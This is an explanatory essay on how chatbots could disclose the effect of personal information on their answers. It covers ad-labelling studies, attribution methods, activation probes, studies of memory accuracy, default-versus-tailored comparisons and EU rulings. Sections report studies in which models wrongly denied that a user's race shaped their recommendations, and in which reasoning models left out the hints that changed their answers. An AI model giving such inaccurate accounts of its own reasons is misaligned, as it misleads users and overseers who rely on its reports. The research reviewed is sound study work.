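A source list helps only people who open it. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested a disclosure that users also had to open, in a chatbot that worked targeted ads into its answers. They gave the chatbot to 179 people, who thought they were assessing its personality. Some received no ads, some received unlabelled ads, and 58 received ads with a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response. Clicking the link opened a window that explained why the ad had appeared and could show the profile the system had built of the user.

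Only four of the 58 clicked the link, or three according to another passage in the paper. About half said they had not noticed it. They had many chances to notice and click it, since the chatbot advertised products nearly eight times in an average conversation.

More people typed their questions and requests into the chat, asking why the chatbot was showing them a product or telling it to stop. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest building privacy and advertising controls into the conversation.

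People might be more curious about their own memories than about an ad in a half-hour study on an unfamiliar chatbot. But the result is similar at the Dutch news service Blendle, where about one in ten readers ever looked at the reasons behind an icon. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep such links discreet. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, and trusted the chatbot less when the ads were labelled.

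### Why the model's own account is unreliable

Google encourages users to ask Gemini about the personal information behind an answer. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026) lists "Did you use any info from past chats" as a follow-up users can type, and Woodward tells users to ask Gemini for more information if it doesn't explain an answer. OpenAI's rules require its models to answer such questions fully and correctly.

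A model may not be able to name the personal information that shaped its answer. When a user asks why it recommended something, the model generates an explanation the same way it generated the recommendation. It can draw on the conversation and any personal information still in its input. But it doesn't rerun the original question without that information, so it has no direct evidence of what it would otherwise have written. It may produce the explanation that best fits the conversation, much as an outsider reading the transcript would.

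Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested how well these explanations match what happened. They generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The requests varied in test scores, budgets and preferences, and in how they revealed the user's race:

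- Some gave no indication of race.
- Some used grammar associated with a racial group's dialect.
- Some mentioned an activity or organization associated with a group, such as volunteering for a charity that mainly serves Black communities.
- Some stated it, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black".

For each answer, the researchers used official statistics to average the share of people in the recommended places who were of the user's race. If a model suggested three neighbourhoods that were 10%, 20% and 30% Black, the average for a Black user would be 20%. They then asked the model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations.

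If the models' replies were accurate, the recommendations that came with a "no" should have looked like those for users who gave no indication of race. GPT-4o's neighbourhood recommendations show what happened instead:

| User's race | Average share when the model said yes | When it said no | When the request gave no indication of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Hispanic | 49.0% | 38.3% | 35.2% |
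| Asian | 18.5% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| White | No cases | 39.3% | 39.2% |

The replies were somewhat informative, because recommendations shifted much more when the model answered yes. But on average they also shifted when it answered no, except for White users. Some of these shifts were larger than GPT-4o's. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended averaged 17.8% Black residents, against 11.3% with no indication of race. In a few cases there was almost no shift. GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations for Black users averaged 11.2% both when it answered no and when there was no indication of race.

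The models almost always answered yes when a user who was not White had stated their race. When the only clue was a dialect or activity associated with a race, they answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. Users who revealed their race unintentionally were therefore the least likely to get a correct answer, though they need one most, because users who state their race already know that the model has the information.

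These averages don't show that every "no" was false. A small number of recommendations may have changed a lot while most stayed the same. A model may also react to a clue without inferring anyone's race. If someone mentions volunteering for a charity, a model might suggest neighbourhoods near the charity's offices. "No, your race didn't influence this" would be true in a narrow sense, but it would still mislead a user who wanted to know why those neighbourhoods were on the list.

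The reasons the models gave for their recommendations also varied with race. Even when students differed only in dialect and all described the same concern about cost, the models emphasized part-time work more for Black students and lenient admissions more for Hispanic students. A student who asked why a university was on the list might therefore get an explanation that was itself personalized.

### Do reasoning models do better?

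Kantharuban and colleagues tested models from 2024, which answered straight away. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and this text might show what influenced their answers. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

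*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a different set of hints and found a rate of 59% for R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that did not reason first.

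Reasoning therefore seems to help a good deal, but at least in early 2025 it often left out the real cause. A hint is a fairly good stand-in for a memory, since both are text in the model's input that can push it towards one answer. But the tests had one correct answer and one planted influence, whereas a request for career advice has many possible answers and might come with a dozen memories. The models are also several generations old, and current ones may name the real cause more often. Even so, a user who asks about a particular answer can't tell whether the reply is accurate.

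Chatbots could answer part of the question without relying on the model's account of itself. The software that fetches memories can keep a record of them and, when a user asks what the chatbot used, could give that record to the model to read out. This would reliably show which memories the system had retrieved, but not which ones had changed the answer.

### Removing one item at a time

To find out which personal information affected an answer, a developer can remove one item from the user's profile, generate the answer again several times, and see what changes. The same method measures the effect of personalization as a whole when the developer removes the entire profile.

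Suppose a user asks a chatbot where to go for a long weekend, and the chatbot retrieves four items: a saved memory that she dislikes flying, an old chat about a panic attack on a plane, a receipt for hiking boots, and an instruction to keep answers short. To find out why the chatbot suggested only places she could reach by train, the developer generates 20 answers with all four items and 20 more for each version with something removed, then counts how many in each set suggest a flight.

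| Personal information given to the model | Answers that suggest a flight, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All four items | 2 |
| Without the boots receipt | 3 |
| Without the instruction to be brief | 2 |
| Without the saved memory about flying | 3 |
| Without the chat about the panic attack | 2 |
| Without both the memory and the chat | 13 |

The memory and the chat carry the same information, and either is enough to keep flights out of the answer. Removing both raises the number of answers with flights from 2 to 13, or by 55 percentage points, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Removing any single item changes almost nothing, so a developer who tested only one item at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

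One solution is to measure each item's effect with the other present and with it absent, then average the two. With the chat present, removing the memory adds one answer with a flight (from 2 to 3). With the chat absent, it adds 11 (from 2 to 13). The average is 6 out of 20 answers, or 30 points. The same calculation gives the chat 25 points, and the two add up to the full 55. Economists call this a Shapley value and use it to divide credit among people who produced something together.

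A disclosure may be simpler if it groups items of personal information by the fact they contain. "I left out flights because you dislike flying" is clearer than a list of two documents with a score for each, and it gives the user something to correct. To test whether that fact affected the answer, the developer would remove every item that contains it. Finding them all is difficult because ten years of train tickets, for example, might also reveal a dislike of flying.

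The method requires many more answers than the one the user asked for. At 20 answers per version, testing each of the four items separately takes five versions and 100 answers. Testing every combination takes 16 versions and 320 answers, and with ten items it would take 1,024 versions and more than 20,000 answers. Even then, 20 answers per version give imprecise results. The difference between 2 and 3 in the table has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 5 points would take around 330 answers per version.

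Other methods need less computation. *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, removes random groups of passages from a model's input and calculates how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the rest. It then fits a simple equation that scores each passage by its effect on that likelihood. A few dozen calculations are usually enough, and the model doesn't have to write any new answers. To reduce computation further, a company could use the method only when a user asks for an explanation or the question concerns something important, such as medicine or money.

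Users can't easily run these tests themselves. According to Google, Gemini's switch for a single chat turns off past chats, instructions and connected apps together. ChatGPT's temporary chats offer a similar all-or-nothing choice. To test one memory, a user would have to delete every copy of it, and OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect right away.

### What the EU's highest court requires

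European law already recognizes explanations of this type. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check had produced its result, and the dispute was about what counts as "meaningful information" under the GDPR.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in a form the person can understand, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court added that it could be sufficient to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. The Austrian customer, for example, might learn that they would have passed the check if one unpaid bill had not been on file. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must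 give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling probably doesn't cover most chatbot answers, such as a suggestion for a weekend trip, because it concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. But it requires more than a list of sources. A list of the records Dun & Bradstreet consulted would not have shown the customer which one led to the refusal. A plausible reason written afterwards by a language model would not be enough either, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did.

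A credit check is also easier to explain than a chatbot's answer because it has one result, and the customer knows which result they wanted. Personal information can change a page of career advice in many ways, so someone first has to decide which change to look for.

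## Showing users what the system has inferred about them

A source list can show a user that Gemini used photos from a golf course, but not that it inferred the user loves golf. A system could instead display its inferences, such as "loves golf", "probably in their thirties" or "on a tight budget", and let the user say which are wrong.

Developers can look for these inferred traits in stored text or in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. ChatGPT's memory summary and Gemini's memory page describe the user in plain words, so users can read them. But when a chatbot adjusts an answer to someone's dialect, any guess about that person exists only in the activations, and developers need an extra tool to read it.

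### Reading a user model from activations

TalkTuner, a research prototype from 2024, had a dashboard beside its chat window. The dashboard showed an estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updated it during the conversation. The estimate was read from the model's activations, which requires access to the model's internals, so the designers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

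The tool is called a linear probe. At each stage of processing, LLaMa2Chat-13B represents a token as a list of 5,120 numbers, *h*. The probe has a weight for each of those numbers, *w*, and a constant, *b*. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂₀*h*₅₁₂₀ + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

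A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations with users whose traits they already know. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a later re-analysis, explains that TalkTuner's training data came from chatbots playing users with a given trait, in 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait. On such conversations, the probes that read the user's traits were right 94% to 98% of the time.

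Users could also change the estimates. The software then added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations (*h* + *αw*), which raised the score for the chosen trait, and the model wrote its answer using the altered activations. The conversation stayed the same. When socioeconomic status was set to "low", direct flights disappeared from an answer about travelling to Hawaii. From a list of inferred traits, the user could have learned that the system assumed a low status, but not that this assumption removed the direct flights.

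In a study with 19 people, the dashboard's estimates were 78% accurate on average after six turns of conversation, and less accurate for women than for men. If each of the four estimates independently had a 78% chance of being right, only about 37% of users would see four correct ones (0.78⁴ ≈ 0.37), and the rest would have something to correct. Participants strongly wanted to see the user model, although it made some of them uncomfortable.

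*What gives you away*, a forum post that replicated the probes, suggests that the errors about women arise partly because the probe starts with a strong lean towards "male". A neutral message scored 2.75 for "male", or 94%. Mentioning being a "dad of three" raised the score to 5.5, or 99.6%, while "mum of three" lowered it by the same amount, to 0, or 50%. A mother who saw "50% male" on a dashboard might think the chatbot had ignored what she said, even though it had shifted the estimate a long way.

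### The user or the user's words?

A dashboard discloses something about the model only if its probes detect something the model uses. Viegas (2024), one of TalkTuner's designers, raised this problem in a talk. If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that they are wealthy. But it may be detecting the word "Rolls-Royce" rather than any conclusion the model has drawn about the person. If so, it might also label a chauffeur as wealthy for mentioning the car he drives at work.

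*How High Is 0.6?* tested how much of the probes' accuracy wording alone could explain. Classifiers given only the text of the conversations, not the activations, did almost as well as the probes. They matched the probes at 98% for age and beat them for education, 97% to 96%. The probes' high accuracy therefore can't establish that LLaMa2Chat-13B has a user model, though it may still have one. A fair test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

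The Hawaii example is separate evidence, because the answer changed while the wording stayed the same. But it shows only that the model can act on a trait when someone pushes its activations in that direction, not that it was already doing so. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It studied how cues such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration shift a model's recommendations. The more a cue changed the activations in certain layers, the more the recommendations shifted, and the researchers could use the same internal signal to suppress the shift.

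Other researchers have trained probes on clearer examples. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class. They found that models also represent demographic traits suggested by names and occupations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) included a "no information" category in its probes. When users had not stated their demographics, the models mostly made no assumption, but stereotypical content could lead them to make one. A dashboard with this category could display "unknown" instead of a weak guess.

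The four estimates also leave out any assumption the system makes that nobody has trained a probe to detect, such as that a user is lonely or can't cook. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about the first model's activations in ordinary language. This could reveal many more traits, but users would again be relying on a fluent explanation that they can't easily check.

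### Saved memories and invented details

Researchers can check stored text more directly, by comparing it with what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by people who had requested their data under EU law. ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a detectable request from the user, such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates.

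Most of these memories were accurate. Dash and colleagues describe 84% as directly grounded in what users had said, but that figure measures shared wording and counts matches with ChatGPT's own earlier memories as well as with the user's messages. When they compared memories only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%.

In the same study, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some ratings may be too low because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

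MirageBench, a test from August 2026, produced much worse results. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present for the user. Another model checked every claim about the user in the answers. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims relied on a stereotype or had no basis.

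| | ChatGPT memories | MirageBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers checked | Notes saved for later use | Claims in newly written answers |
| What the model knew about the user | What real users had said in their chats | Three facts about an invented person |
| Weakly supported or unsupported | 9% of memories | 35% to 49% of claims |

The difference comes largely from the tasks. In one MirageBench task, models had to describe the user's home. A model told only that someone is a software engineer, went climbing and has a cat has to invent details, and 58% of the claims in these descriptions went beyond the evidence. When the task was to suggest birthday presents, where a model could suggest climbing gear, the figure was 27%. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and give evidence, at most 4.6% of the inferences were incorrect. MirageBench therefore shows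 how readily models fill gaps when a task encourages it, and doesn't imply that 40% of ChatGPT's memories are false.

The two studies are compatible. Together they show that even if every entry on a memory page is accurate, an answer could rely on a guess that the chatbot never saved and the page doesn't show.

AI systems can also store their guesses in memory and keep them there. In a small pilot with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 19 inferred traits to 125. One profile still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The instructions told the models to keep earlier traits, which partly explains the growth.

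A developer might ask the model itself to label its guesses. When Sun and colleagues tried this, models that labelled a smaller share of their claims as unsupported tended to have a larger share judged unsupported. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims as unsupported, but the judge put the figure at 49%. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58%, and the judge put the figure at 43%. The correlation between the models' own ranking and the judge's was −0.60, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no real relationship. The researchers call the result exploratory and suggest that some models label their claims more strictly than others. Within a single model, the labels were moderately useful for finding its worst answers. But a user choosing between two chatbots can't assume that the one with fewer "guess" labels guesses less.

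Models also make errors with real conversations that artificial test data may not reveal. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people judged traits that a model had extracted from real and artificial chats, and found problems more often in those from real chats. Of the traits they were unsure about, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as the inference from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 16% came from mistaking details of a task for facts about the user, as when the model recorded five years of marketing experience from a made-up cover letter.

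Many of these errors can be fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to flag doubtful traits and sent them back for revision. In a test with 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. A company could run a similar check before asking users to review anything.

### How people react

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Participants rated 215 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves. They were mostly curious, and rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

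Some inferences made people uncomfortable because they were wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about them. In other cases, the inference was accurate but the participant didn't want anyone to know it. Of the 215 inferences, 22 were inaccurate and made people uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate but still did. People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she saw a suggestion that she might be socially isolated.

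That reaction could count for or against disclosure. If ChatGPT had already inferred that she was isolated and used this in its answers, showing her the inference would upset her but let her object to it. But these inferences came from the researchers' own software, so ChatGPT may never have made them. A company that analyzed a user's chats again to fill a dashboard could create sensitive information that its chatbot would never have used. Disclosure only requires showing the traits that the system already stores or uses.

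Participants also cared about who would use an inference. Their average comfort with the AI company using one was 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Most participants knew a lot about AI, and people with less experience may react differently.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet about inferences. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, had 348 people fill in a short profile and then look at an ad for an online art gallery. Beside the ad, some saw a message that it was based on information they had stated, some saw a message that it was based on information "that we inferred about you", and the rest saw no message. Average interest in the gallery, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

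| Message beside the ad | Interest |
|---|---|
| Based on stated information | 3.10 |
| No message | 2.96 |
| Based on inferred information | 2.52 |

Telling users that the system had relied on information they stated made no statistically significant difference to their interest compared with showing no message, but admitting to an inference reduced it. In a later test on a shopping-rewards website, the words "based on what you've shared with us" increased clicks on recommended products. A company that chose its disclosures by their effect on sales would therefore mention what users had stated and leave out what it had inferred, even though users need to check the inferences more.

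The experiment provides less evidence about whether disclosure is good for users. Lower interest is a loss for the gallery, but it could be a sensible reaction to a company that makes guesses about its customers. The message didn't name any trait, so participants couldn't tell whether the supposed inference was true. Kim and colleagues also made the messages conspicuous, whereas most companies require users to click for an explanation.

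### The cost of correcting mistakes

Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct false inferences, restrict the use of some true ones, and let others expire. Most chatbot controls mainly let users choose what to keep or delete. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work. That memory is true, so he has nothing to correct, but he might want to keep it for jokes and exclude it from everything else.

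Reviewing inferences also takes time. At ten seconds each, checking the 125 traits in GPT-5.5's profiles would take about 20 minutes. People have fewer saved memories. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) counted 12,112 from 766 people, or about 16 each, and found that most were mundane. A long page would make the few that matter hard to find. Users would have an easier time if the chatbot mentioned a doubtful trait before using it for something important, for example by writing "I've assumed you rent your home" before giving insurance advice.

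Some of the information on such a page is very private. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not remember such details unless explicitly asked. About half of all memories described the user's state of mind, including fear of failure and loneliness. Anyone who can open the account can read them, so a clear and complete user model would also help a suspicious partner or a thief learn about the user. But if the page were hidden, the system would still hold the information, and users couldn't delete memories they didn't know about.

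Correcting a trait can reveal private information. If a dashboard says that someone has health insurance and they change this to "no", the company replaces a wrong guess with a confirmed fact. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied this problem in simulated conversations between a chatbot with memory and 300 artificial users, whose traits came from US census records. When users said nothing, wrong values stayed in memory, and the system often used them again. Refusing to discuss a trait didn't protect users either. When users refused to talk about health insurance, for example, the system became more likely to predict that they had none, whether or not that was true.

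The most effective remedy was to instruct the chatbot not to state, presuppose or ask about personal traits unless the user raised them. This reduced what the system could infer about users to roughly the level without memory, and preserved most of the improvement in the answers. But Kaneko and colleagues mainly used language models to play the users, and their pilot had only eight people.

This result complicates disclosure because a chatbot that keeps mentioning its guesses may prompt users to reveal more about themselves. A dashboard could reduce this risk with a "don't assume" button next to each trait. Pressing it would set the trait to "unknown" without asking for the true value. The system would also have to avoid treating the button press as a clue about the trait.

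### When a wrong trait shapes the answer

Suppose a chauffeur who drives a Rolls-Royce at work asks a chatbot where to go on holiday. It infers that he is wealthy and suggests only expensive resorts. A faithful disclosure has to include that inference, even though it is wrong, because it shaped the answer.

A company that checks inferred traits before displaying them might find little evidence that the chauffeur is wealthy. If it leaves that trait off the dashboard, it should also stop the model from using it. Otherwise the model could still tailor its answers to a trait the chauffeur can't see, as with the man whose chatbot stops mentioning his stammer but still acts on it.

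The same problem can arise when the chauffeur corrects the trait himself. He might change "wealthy" to "modest income" on his memory page, but the conversation would still mention the Rolls-Royce, so the model could again infer that he is wealthy and list luxury hotels while the page says "modest income". *Reading Between the Prompts* found that even when users stated their demographics, stereotypical content still shifted the models' internal representation of people in some groups.

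TalkTuner's controls avoid part of this problem by changing the model's activations directly. But TalkTuner uses one set of probes to estimate the user's traits and another to change the activations. The first set reads the activations after a prompt that asks the model about the user, and the second works at the end of the user's message, so the estimate on the dashboard could differ from whatever is influencing the answer.

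A user can also wrongly blame an accurate trait for an answer. If the dashboard correctly shows that the chauffeur is in his fifties, he might think his age led to the expensive resort suggestions and remove it, but still get the same suggestions. Removing one trait at a time, as a developer can do with stored memories, could show him that the system's false guess about his wealth was the cause.

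## Showing the default answer beside the tailored one

A chatbot could also show users the answer it would have given without their personal information. If the chauffeur saw his list of expensive resorts beside a list that included campsites and cheap hotels, he would know that something about him had changed the suggestions, even if he didn't know what. Users can't see this effect from a list of sources or inferred traits, which only shows what may have influenced the answer.

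### Four designs

Developers could offer the comparison in four ways:

| Design | What the user has to do | What the user has to read | Extra answers the chatbot writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button that regenerates the answer without personalization | Press it | Two answers, one after the other | One per press |
| A separate unpersonalized chat | Open it and ask again | Two answers in different chats | One per repeated question |
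| Two answers side by side | Nothing | Two answers every time | One for every question |
| A short statement of what differs | Nothing | One sentence | At least one for every question checked |

The button and the separate chat add few extra answers for the chatbot to write because most people will rarely use them, but they help only users who already suspect a problem. Illingworth, whose research tool filtered out useful papers for months, would have had no reason to press the button, because he was pleased with the results. The other two designs also reach users who suspect nothing, but they require the chatbot to write many more answers.

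### What Gemini and ChatGPT offer

Google says Gemini users can regenerate a personalized response by selecting "Try without personalization." According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, the ordinary regenerate button works only on the latest response in a chat, and users can switch between versions with arrows. If "Try without personalization" works the same way, users can switch between the tailored and default answers but can't go back and check earlier ones.

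The regenerated answer may still depend on personal information, because the button presumably keeps earlier messages in the chat, as Gemini's off switch for a chat does. If the chauffeur had mentioned the Rolls-Royce two messages earlier, Gemini could list the same resorts again, and he might wrongly conclude that it would suggest them to anyone.

ChatGPT users can get an unpersonalized answer in a separate, temporary chat, which stays out of their history. Since 27 August 2026, they have been able to choose whether to personalize these chats. The unpersonalized version was the default at launch, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026). Apart from OpenAI's usual safety exception, this version doesn't use memory, custom instructions or optional plugins. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users have to choose a version before they send the first message and can't switch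 later.

A new chat leaves out the earlier messages that Gemini would keep, so it comes closer to a blank account, but it can also leave out context the question needs. Someone who asks "So should I do it?" after ten messages about a pension would have to retype the background in a new chat, and they may word it differently, which can itself change the answer. ChatGPT's new answer may also be longer only because the new chat lacks an instruction to be brief.

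Since the August change, a user can run a cleaner test by opening two temporary chats, one personalized and one not, and pasting the same question into both. Neither chat creates memories while it stays temporary, so the first can't affect the second. Someone deciding what to do with their savings might go to this trouble, though few people would for a dinner recipe.

### What a comparison adds to a source list

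In the savings example, a source list would show the saved memory that the user is cautious, but not whether that memory reversed the advice, softened its tone or did nothing. If the default answer recommended the index fund and the tailored one advised against it, the user could easily see that the memory may have reversed the advice.

Comparisons can also reveal omissions. If the default answer suggests paying off credit card debt first and the tailored one never mentions debt, the user can ask why. The comparison doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own behavior, which is often inaccurate. It can even expose the effect of a guess that the system never wrote down, as long as the default answer was produced without the information behind that guess.

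Comparing the two answers doesn't show what caused the difference, however. A user with 40 saved memories might learn that together they changed the advice, but not which one to correct. A source list could narrow down the possibilities, so the two forms of disclosure are more useful together.

### How a comparison can mislead

Two answers can differ by chance. Suppose again that the chatbot recommends the fund 70% of the time by default and 25% of the time when it uses the memory. The chatbot could show one answer of each kind, or write five of each and show the most common advice from each set. The last row of the table covers the case where the memory has no effect and both rates are 70%.

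| What the user sees | One answer of each kind | Majority of five of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Default yes, tailored no (correct) | 52.5% | 75% |
| The same advice twice (effect hidden) | 40% | 23% |
| Default no, tailored yes (wrong direction) | 7.5% | 2% |
| Different advice, when the memory has no effect (false alarm) | 42% | 27% |

Ten answers are better than two, but they still produce a false alarm more than a quarter of the time. Showing the counts would be more honest than showing only the majority answer, since a user who sees "4 of 5" beside "3 of 5" can tell that the difference is small.

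The chatbot could also remove the randomness by always picking the most probable token. The two answers would then no longer differ by chance, but a tiny change in the probabilities could reverse the advice, and a large one might not change it.

Users may also mistake the default answer for the correct one. Recommending an index fund is reasonable for someone who won't need the money for years. But if this user needs it next spring for a house deposit, the tailored advice against the fund is better, even if the chatbot gave it for a different reason. A blank account is only one possible baseline, too. "Answer without your saved information" would therefore be a more accurate label than "standard answer", and much more accurate than "unbiased answer".

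At 240 words a minute, a user needs about 1 minute 40 seconds to read one 400-word answer and 3 minutes 20 seconds to read two, before comparing them. Generating the second answer can also nearly double the computing cost. For common questions, a company could reduce that cost by writing default answers once and reusing them, because a default answer doesn't depend on who is asking. This wouldn't work when the question itself includes personal details.

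### Stating the difference in one sentence

A chatbot could instead write the default answers in the background, compare them with the tailored ones, and tell the user only what differs. For the savings question, it might write:

> I usually recommend an index fund in answer to this question, but I'm less likely to when I use my note that you're cautious with money.

The sentence names the information so the user can correct it, and gives the usual advice so the user knows what to ask about. It mentions only a change in likelihood because some default answers also advised against the fund. A link could open one of the default answers.

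One sentence can't cover every change. To notice a missing warning about fees, for example, the system would have to compare the facts, options and warnings in the answers as well as the recommendation. It would probably use another language model for this, which could miss something. But that model would have both sets of answers in its input, whereas a model explaining its own advice has only the answer it gave.

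### Facebook users see what the filter hid

FeedVis, a research tool, showed Facebook users their personalized feed beside an unfiltered one. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, tested it with 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois. One column contained every story a participant's friends had posted over a week or less, and the other contained only the stories Facebook had put in the participant's News Feed.

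Of the 40 participants, 25 had not known that Facebook filtered their feeds. They thought they missed stories because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. People who had been on Facebook for longer or had more friends were no more likely to know. Those who knew were more likely to post, adjust their settings or manage a Facebook page. Using a chatbot for a long time may likewise not teach people what it personalizes.

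Seven participants had wrongly assumed that friends whose stories Facebook hid didn't post. Many participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or even angry when they saw what they had missed.

FeedVis also let participants change the results. On average, they moved 43% of their friends between the categories "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown", but in a sample of individual stories, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". More than half came to appreciate the filter during the session, often because the hidden stories were things like birthday messages between other people. Seeing the default can therefore make people more confident in personalization if the personalization has mostly removed clutter.

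Two to six months later, 30 participants answered follow-up questions. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one said they had begun trying to influence what they saw, for example by changing how they used the "like" button. Thirteen had started using Facebook's feed settings, mostly to sort stories by date. One person had stopped using Facebook because she felt she was "being lied to".

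The study had no control group and relied on people's own reports of what they did afterwards. Participants also spent one to three hours in the lab, far longer than anyone would spend using a button under a chatbot's answer. Facebook was an easier case because the hidden stories already existed, so a story missing from the second column was one that Facebook had left out. A chatbot has to write its default answer, which could differ from the tailored one by chance.

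### Preferring an answer and judging it

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants each read ten everyday scenarios with two replies from an assistant that offers help without being asked. One reply was personalized and the other was a baseline, shown in random order. Participants said the personalized reply felt more appropriate 62% of the time.

This is only indirect evidence about showing chatbot users both answers. The researchers tailored the replies to invented people, whom the participants knew nothing about, so the result can't show that people prefer answers tailored to themselves. Participants may have preferred the personalized assistant simply because it timed its suggestions better. They often rejected a suggestion because it came "too early" or "too late", which could annoy anyone.

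The study also measured preference rather than judgement, and the two can differ. In Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment, people liked the personalized explanations best but judged the cameras less accurately with them. A direct test would show people the default and tailored answers to their own questions, and check whether they made better decisions or noticed when the system's memory of them was out of date.

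### Europe's right to an option without profiling

European law already gives users of the largest online services a right to something like a default answer. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The usual example is a feed that shows posts in date order. Companies don't have to show the two versions together or explain how they differ, so users have to switch between them to see what profiling changed.

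Even switching to a feed without profiling was difficult on Facebook and Instagram. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta in September 2025. The option was hard to find, and the apps returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. The court held that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue".

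Meta appealed but dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest this in full proceedings later. In March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). By then Meta had changed the apps for most Dutch users. Bits of Freedom reported in May that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

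Bits of Freedom (2025) also complained that people who chose the other feed lost direct access to features such as direct messages. The courts didn't decide this point because the group had not attached a claim to it. Similarly, an unpersonalized temporary chat in ChatGPT turns off plugins, so a user who wants an answer without memory may have to give up a useful tool.

It is unclear how many people use feeds without profiling. According to Fabbri, the European Commission was still seeking outside experts in August 2025 to help measure how often users switch to them. Thirteen of the 30 people who answered the FeedVis follow-up started using feed settings, but only after a long session about what Facebook had hidden from them. The share is probably much lower among people who haven't had such a session.

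### Does Article 38 cover chatbots?

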